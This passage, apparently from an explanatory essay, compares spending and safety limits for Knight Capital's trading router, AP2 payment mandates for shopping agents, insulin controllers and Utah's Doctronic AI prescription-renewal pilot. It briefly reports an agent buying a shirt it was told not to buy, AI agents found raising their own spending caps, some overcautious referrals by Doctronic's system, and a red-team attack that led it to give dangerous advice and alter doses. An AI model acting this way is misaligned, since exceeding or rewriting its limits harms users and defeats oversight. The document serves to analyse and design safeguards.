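The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), calls for most of the limits in an operating envelope.

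| Orders the broker's controls must reject | Equivalent in an operating envelope |
|---|---|
| Any that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance | Cumulative limit |
| Any with a price or size outside set parameters | Per-action limit |
| A run of orders that exceeds those parameters over a short period | Rate limit |
| Any that appear to be duplicates | Condition |
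| Any in securities that the customer may not trade | Condition |

The rule sets no numerical limits. Each broker chooses "appropriate" thresholds, and its controls must be "reasonably designed". Small and large firms can therefore set different limits, but a firm with poor controls can also believe that it complies.

The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own credit threshold. A broker may hand some of the other checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but remains responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

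European rules are more specific about the controls. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have price collars, which block orders too far from a set price, and maximum order values and volumes. Firms must also limit how many messages they send to a market. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff restarts it. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. As in the United States, each firm chooses its own numerical limits.

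### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a year after the US rule took effect, the broker Knight Capital took 45 minutes to build up positions that eventually cost it more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong.

Knight's order router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller "child" orders to the markets to fill them. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

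On July 27, 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.

On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled. From 212 small retail orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

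Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

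### The limit that wasn't connected

The unwanted positions accumulated in Knight's 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million. Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on its overall exposure, so the router kept sending orders.

The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted almost immediately. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions, and the same percentage loss on $2 million would have been only $140,000. A $2 million stop might have caused trouble on other days, because the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in less than a minute at the average rate of growth.

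Knight relied on people to watch its positions. Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or send alerts. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy, so its reports were inaccurate. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Limits on order size or price would have been less useful. The trades averaged about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably have let most of them through. Knight had a limit on order prices, but it didn't cover orders like the 212, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The European limit on repeated executions would have suited this failure well if it counted child orders.

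The SEC also points to comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that needs no estimate of tolerable losses. If a customer wants 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, a further child order of any size is wrong.

Knight had missed these gaps in its reviews. When the rule came in, its staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. One of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, so the firm knew how to build an automatic stop.

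Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings about its controls.

### How a shopping agent gets permission to pay

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 has since replaced the first version's terms, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure login standards, is taking over standardising the protocol.

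AP2 is built on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allows. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom, and goes to the companies that handle the money. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

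A user who is present sees the final basket and approves it, but if she is away, the agent needs limits she signed in advance. Suppose she wants one pair of a certain running shoe, in black or blue, from either of two shops, for at most $100, by tonight. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the following steps.

1. The agent turns her request into a list of limits.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows her the limits. She confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs two "open" mandates. These contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
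3. The agent finds a black pair for $95. The shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, so nobody can change the item or price afterwards without being detected.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment and could be a digital wallet, compares the payment mandates with her limits. It then issues a token, which stands in for her card details.
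6. The shop compares the checkout mandates with her limits and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and the bank that issued her card approves or declines the charge.

The shop and the processor then return signed receipts. The table shows who checks each of the user's limits.

| What she allowed | Where the limit is recorded | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
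| Amount: at most $100 | Payment mandate | The credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| Merchant: either of two shops | Both mandates | The shop, the credential provider, and the card network if it takes part |
| Purpose: one pair of the shoes, in black or blue | Checkout mandate, as a quantity and a list of acceptable items | The shop |
| Expiry: tonight | Both mandates | Each company that verifies a mandate |

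The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for other work. It recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour.

### Weak points in the mandates

The item list is the closest thing to a statement of purpose, and only the shop, which profits from the sale, checks it. The credential provider receives a hash of the checkout, which doesn't reveal what is in the basket. This protects the user's privacy, but it also prevents her wallet from detecting that the agent is buying the wrong thing. She would have to rely on the signed records in a dispute.

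The total amount is easier to check, but a payment mandate can allow repeated purchases within a budget, so whoever enforces the budget must keep track of what has already been spent. Each budget applies to only one mandate. A user who signs three mandates for $100 each has authorised $300, and the shop or wallet that checks one of them may not know about the others.

The AP2 specification also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, because the agent could otherwise use one mandate to approve several purchases. But the specification warns elsewhere that the agent is a potential attacker, and an attacker could ignore this rule, so the credential provider should keep its own record of used mandates and refuse them.

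Card networks play a limited part in this. Under AP2, the credential provider may show the payment mandate to the network and get back a token restricted to the purchase. The shop's processor may also tell the card issuer that an agent was involved. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, which also give an agent a token in place of the card number. However, an ordinary card authorisation includes the amount and the merchant but usually not the items, so the issuer can check the size of a purchase much more easily than its purpose.

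### A charge with no task attached

Luitel (2026), in the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, illustrates a gap in existing records with an agent that is asked to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

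The purchase can go through because many agents use standing permissions. The customer may have connected the agent to her shopping account weeks earlier, and that connection still allows purchases. Her instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider, where the retailer can't see it.

Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number for every company involved to keep in its records. The agent's provider would sign a record linking that number to the user, the agent and the limits the user approved, and the retailer would check the purchase against those limits. The provider would also keep the user's original words, so that an investigator could check whether it had translated them correctly. Because the number could be used to track people across companies, Luitel wants it to be short-lived and visible only to those taking part.

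AP2 supplies some of this. If the retailer required a mandate, the shirt purchase would fail, because the customer never signed one. But AP2 can't help if the retailer still accepts the standing connection. Its specification also doesn't cover how an agent works out the user's task, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone retrieves it. As Luitel notes, it doesn't determine who bears the loss either.

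A mandate can also be wrong from the start. If the agent misunderstands the request and the user approves its list without reading it closely, every later check will confirm the mistake. The signed record would then count against the user in a dispute, even though she never wanted the item.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. The first project it proposes covers agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Shopping agents that visit a retailer usually come from such sources.

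### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), would address part of the problem. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it was referred that day to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

The bill would give people the right to appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms. An earlier draft set the threshold at 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. Platforms would have to admit outside agents on fair terms and could not favour their own, but they could require security measures and revoke a malicious agent's access.

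The agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules. Providers would have duties that users could not waive, such as following instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping auditable records in real time. NIST would identify or develop standards for proving that a user had given an agent a limited permission, and for revoking it.

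These standards could eventually make something like a mandate routine. But the bill does not specify who pays when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its authority, or when an agent's purchase legally binds its user. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. Luitel adds that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. Even if the agent's provider kept perfect records under the bill, the user might be unable to match them to the retailer's.

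The bill could also lead to more attempted thefts, because it would open more platforms to agents and give criminals more places to hide prompt injections. Limits on what each agent can spend would then matter more.

### Who can raise the limit

*AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers found that AI agents could raise their own spending caps. A cap doesn't bound the loss if the agent can raise it, so agents must not be able to change their own limits.

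The market access rule already applies this principle to people. A broker's customer may have good reasons to want a higher credit threshold, but only the broker can grant it. AP2 follows the same principle when the user signs her limits on a screen that no language model controls. An agent with a $100 mandate then needs a new signature to spend $150. This protection fails if the agent can operate whatever she uses to sign, so anyone setting up an agent to make payments should test whether it can change its limit as well as whether it can exceed it.

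### What carries over from trading

Many of the broker's checks work for a shopping agent with little change, especially those that compare numbers or names.

| Check | In trading | In agent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one transaction | Limits on an order's price and size | Carries over as a maximum amount |
| Total exposure | Credit and capital thresholds | Carries over if one company sees all the payments |
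| Who is acting | Only people and accounts that the broker has authorised | Carries over through the agent's key |
| Duplicates | Reject orders that appear to repeat earlier ones | Harder, since the user may want two, and duplicates from different shops look unrelated |
| Purpose | Compare child orders with the customer's order | Works only if the user named the exact item |

A limit on the total is also harder to enforce in payments than in trading. All of Knight's orders left through systems that Knight owned, so it could have stopped them in one place. A shopper may have two cards, a digital wallet and accounts at ten shops. The simplest way to set a firm limit on her agent's total spending is to let it use only one payment account and cap that account. With a prepaid card that holds $200 and can't be topped up automatically, she knows her maximum loss without trusting any of the shops.

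The analogy does not extend to checking an action's purpose. A customer's order to a broker names the share, the quantity and whether to buy or sell, so software can check a child order's purpose by subtraction, as the SEC's comparison for Knight's router would have done. The refund shop's software can make a similar check against its order records.

A shopper's request is often much vaguer. Suppose she asks for a birthday present costing up to $60 for her nine-year-old nephew, and the agent chooses a $55 set of kitchen knives. The amount is within the limit, the shop is on the approved list and the mandate hasn't expired. If the agent put the knives on the list of acceptable items and she approved it, the purchase passes that check too. A second language model might flag knives as a poor present for a child, but a misleading product page could cause it to make the same mistake as the agent.

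The user can avoid some of this by giving the agent less freedom when she can't describe precisely what she wants. An agent that reorders a particular printer cartridge can safely buy it while she is away, because the shop can compare the item's code with the one she signed. For less precise requests, she should for now check the final basket herself. AP2 also lets a merchant ask her to confirm a purchase when the merchant can't tell whether the basket meets her conditions. If she is asked too often, though, she may start approving without looking, like the tired reviewers described earlier.

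When a user lets an agent interpret a vague request alone, the only limit she can count on is the amount it can spend. She should set that amount at what she could afford to lose if the agent bought something useless that she couldn't return. For a birthday present, that might be $60, but for a request to "book a good hotel in New York" it could easily be less than the price of the room.

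## Limits on automated treatment

A wrong dose can cause permanent harm, whereas a shop can get back most of the money it wrongly refunds. Medical limits also have to guard against treating too little, since a missed dose can do as much harm as an extra one.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor that measures glucose about every five minutes, a pump, and software called a controller that adjusts the pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death within hours. Too little causes ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can also kill but usually takes longer.

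The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Control-IQ, a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care, in December 2019. It has the same kinds of limits as the refund agent, plus two fallbacks.

| Limit or fallback | What Control-IQ does |
|---|---|
| Per-action limit | Gives at most 6 units in one automatic correction dose |
| Rate limit | Gives at most one automatic correction an hour |
| Cumulative limit | Pauses once the user has had about half her usual daily insulin within two hours |
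| Low glucose | Suspends background insulin if it predicts a level below 70 mg/dL in the next 30 minutes |
| Lost sensor data | Returns to a preset background rate after about 20 minutes without readings |

The ceilings can't keep the user safe on their own, so the controller also has to respond to her glucose. Suppose she normally takes 40 units of insulin a day, so the controller pauses after about 20 units in two hours. By a common rule of thumb, each unit lowers her glucose by about 45 mg/dL (1,800 divided by her daily total). Twenty units without food could kill her, but a much lower ceiling could leave her short of insulin after a large meal.

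The earliest automatic protection of this kind suspended insulin delivery. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal et al., 2013) tested a pump that stopped for up to two hours when glucose fell to a set level. In a three-month trial with 247 people, it reduced a combined measure of the depth and duration of low glucose at night by about 38 percent. The two-hour maximum protects users from ketoacidosis if the sensor is wrong or they sleep through the alarm.

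When sensor readings stop arriving, the controller returns to the background rate that the user and her doctor chose in advance, which is what an ordinary pump would deliver. Shutting off the pump would be dangerous if it left her without insulin for several hours. Returning to the background rate doesn't protect her from false readings. If the sensor reads too high, the controller may give insulin she doesn't need, and only the dose ceilings limit the harm.

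### What the FDA requires of a controller

The FDA's rule for these controllers, 21 CFR 862.1356, sets no maximum dose. Like the market access rule for brokers, it leaves the numerical limits to the company. The manufacturer must specify which sensors and pumps may connect to the controller, show that intended users can operate it safely, and supply clinical data representative of those users.

The rule is most detailed about lost connections. The manufacturer must show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it returns. The manufacturer's tests must cover events that occur while the connection is down, such as a dose command or a blocked tube, and confirm that the system handles and records them properly. A tester might cut the connection just after the controller orders a dose, then check that the pump doesn't deliver the dose twice when the connection returns.

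Developers can test dangerous cases in simulation before involving patients. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of some insulin controllers. It contains 300 simulated people with type 1 diabetes, and developers can use it to test how a controller responds to false sensor readings or to meals that are reported but never eaten.

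Clinical trials then measure what happens to real users. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) followed 168 people, 112 of whom used Control-IQ. The users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 percent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 percent. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but with 112 users, the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of nearly 3 percent over six months. The FDA can therefore require companies to keep collecting data on rare harm after a product goes on sale.

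### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a system for which nobody had set such requirements. Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal law don't allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

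The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and works much like an operating envelope. Although it is headed "Draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. It lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

| Part of the envelope | Doctronic's terms |
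|---|---|
| Permitted action | Renew an existing prescription for a listed drug |
| Size of one renewal | 30, 60 or 90 days' supply |
| Total | A limited number of renewals, which varies by drug, before the patient must see a clinician |
| Exclusions | New prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled substances |
| Conditions | The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the name and drug must match |

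The system then checks Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug still works. It must also refer cases that are complex, fall outside guidelines or contain conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any time. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

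Ordinary software can enforce the drug list, but the safeguard for complex cases depends on the AI recognising them correctly. The agreement also sets no daily limit on renewals, so one misunderstood drug interaction could affect many patients.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes drugs for which the memo says recent laboratory tests matter: metformin (kidney tests), several statins (liver tests) and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone (thyroid tests).

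### Three phases of review

Doctronic's system gets more freedom as it treats more patients.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
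| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

The agreement sets the review at 250 patients in total and doesn't mention classes of drug. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), both relying on Politico, instead described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class.

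Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each of the drug list's nine classes would mean 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is about 1.3 patients per drug if each patient renews one. Before the pilot moves on, physicians might review dozens of prescriptions for blood pressure drugs but only a few for blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding.

Doctronic is not supposed to move to the next phase just by reaching 250 patients. It must first show consistent safety in the current phase, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). But the agreement sets no passing threshold for any of its measures, and none of them is a count of patients harmed. Doctronic must separately report any harm it learns of, and in phase three it must review clinical outcomes once a year.

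### The first five months

Utah published early results from its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31 percent of those referrals overcautious.

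Of every 100 requests, the system and the physician agreed to renew about 66. For about 6 more, the system would have issued a renewal but the physician wanted more information first. The system made about 19 justified referrals and 9 unnecessary ones. The state welcomed the extra caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The pilot was still in phase one, which covers 250 patients, so the results probably come from no more than 250 people.

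Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two physicians approved 97 percent of recommended renewals. This figure is less informative than the 91 percent because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the approval rate. A fairer check would also give the second physician some of the cases the first had approved.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Its result is compatible with the 91 percent because the tasks differ. Urgent-care clinicians mostly treat new problems, whereas renewing a drug for a chronic condition depends on what has changed since the last visit. It was also easier to match on treatment plans than on diagnoses, which agreed in only 81 percent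 of cases. In at least 91 cases, therefore, the plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed.

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, says that an independent evaluation has begun and that physicians agree with the system about as often as they do with each other. On October 9, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still counted Doctronic among the state's pilots and reported that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the wider programme.

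### The red-team report

Mindgard, a British company that sells security tests for AI, attacked Doctronic's AI on its own initiative. MedCity News (2026) reports that Mindgard got the AI to give dangerous medical advice and to alter prescription doses. Doctronic and the state office replied that these weaknesses don't reflect the system that handles renewals in the pilot.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written about three months after the launch, acknowledges that the system may be vulnerable to attack. It says the safeguards greatly reduce the chance of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authority. By then, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

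Mindgard's result is good evidence that a user can manipulate Doctronic's language model. It doesn't show that a pharmacy would have received a dangerous prescription, because the pilot also has a drug list, a check of pharmacy records and, for now, a physician.

The state's reply is convincing for controlled substances if the hard stop runs in software outside the model. But the stop doesn't prevent a wrong dose of a permitted drug. The check against pharmacy records should catch an altered dose, but only if the model can't change the result. Assurances about typical users don't cover people who try to deceive the system.

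Testers could settle much of this by attacking the version used in the pilot, with its output connected to a test pharmacy, and counting the forbidden prescriptions that arrive. They should also play patients who simply want their medicine, because someone afraid of losing a prescription may deny having side effects without using any attack technique.

### Physicians' objections and the case for access

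On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They had learned about it only after it started. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also rejects the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

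Without the visit, physicians also lose a chance to find other problems. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care. A renewal could be correct and still leave a patient's new heart problem undetected.

Utah refused to suspend the pilot because a physician still approved every renewal. The state's first argument for continuing is that many people can't easily see a physician. By one estimate in its memo, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Some people stop their treatment while they wait, which could lead to a stroke if they had been taking a blood thinner.

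The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also compares the system with current practice, in which covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue after little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The office concedes that the comparison isn't perfect, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them. It also accepts that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system treats.

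The memo cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. This shows that the problem is serious, but not how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. Cost, side effects and forgetfulness also stop people from taking their medicine. The state said on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

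The state's position is reasonable for phase one, when patients face about the same risk as with other online renewals. The board's objection is much stronger in phase two, when a wrong renewal reaches the patient before any physician sees it.

The state has tightened some of the terms. In its memo, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and set conditions for several other drugs. For example, before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system should ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and send any patient who answers yes to a physician. The initial supply should be limited to 30 days, and current laboratory results should be on file.

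The office decided against requiring access to a patient's full medical record, because that would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It recommended that Doctronic ask for the record or offer a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if the patient declines both. These notes will provide useful data on why records are missing, but they don't protect patients who decline. A record or a visit should be compulsory for the riskier drugs.

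### Why agreement doesn't measure rare harm

Suppose physicians review 1,000 renewals from each of two systems. They question 90 of the first system's renewals because they want a recent blood test, and every test turns out normal. They question only one of the second system's renewals, a blood thinner for a patient with internal bleeding. The agreement rate is 91 percent for the first system and 99.9 percent for the second, but the second is more dangerous.

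Doctronic partly deals with this by rating the risk of each disagreement. Early in the pilot, all the reported disagreements were rated between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. But the ratings can't reveal mistakes that the system and the physician both make. The physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention her new kidney disease, both may approve a drug that will harm her, and the case will count as agreement.

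The first two phases also include too few patients to rule out rare serious harm. If none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. If none of the 1,250 patients in the two phases did, it could still be as high as 0.24 percent, or 24 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious harm, all followed closely enough to detect it.

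Sampling in phase three won't fill the gap. If one of a month's 1,000 renewals is dangerous, a 10 percent sample has only a 10 percent chance of including it. Physicians would find more of the serious mistakes by reviewing every renewal of a high-risk drug and a small sample of the rest.

### What should permit a wider envelope

The evidence needed to relax a limit depends on the worst that could happen without it. Utah has applied this idea to Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes eight topical acne treatments. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before release and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10 percent a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Even if none of those 500 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.6 percent. That may be tolerable for acne treatments,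 whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for blood thinners.

For a system like Doctronic's, each change calls for different evidence.

| Change | Evidence that should come first |
|---|---|
| From review before release to review afterwards | Outside physicians decide each case without seeing the AI's answer, with enough cases in every drug class. Testers fail to get a forbidden prescription through the complete system. |
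| From reviewing every renewal to sampling | Follow-up of patients, including hospital visits and interrupted treatment, shows a rate of serious harm below a maximum chosen in advance. |
| A new drug, or a new version of the AI | The new drug or version goes through review before release, whatever the old one achieved. |

The last row matters because Doctronic expects to make such changes. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, and his colleague Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. A system tuned to refer fewer patients would approve cases that the tested version sent to a physician, so the earlier results would not apply to them. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy, warns of such "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product with less scrutiny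 than the original received.

Someone other than the company should decide whether the evidence is good enough. In two of Utah's newer pilots, including August AI's service for renewing prescriptions, regulators must approve in writing any reduction in human oversight. For Nolla, a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Both measures would improve Doctronic's agreement.

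Shorter renewals should also come before longer ones. An insulin controller gets a new glucose reading every five minutes and can correct itself, but a wrong renewal may go unnoticed until the patient feels ill or the supply runs out. Starting every patient on 30-day renewals instead of 90-day ones would cut the longest time a single mistake could last by two thirds, but would mean more requests.

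Narrowing the envelope should be as easy as widening it. Utah can modify or cancel the pilot at any time, but officials would first have to notice a problem and agree on what to do. The agreement could instead list events that would automatically return the affected drug to review before release, such as a serious injury or a set number of errors in a monthly sample.
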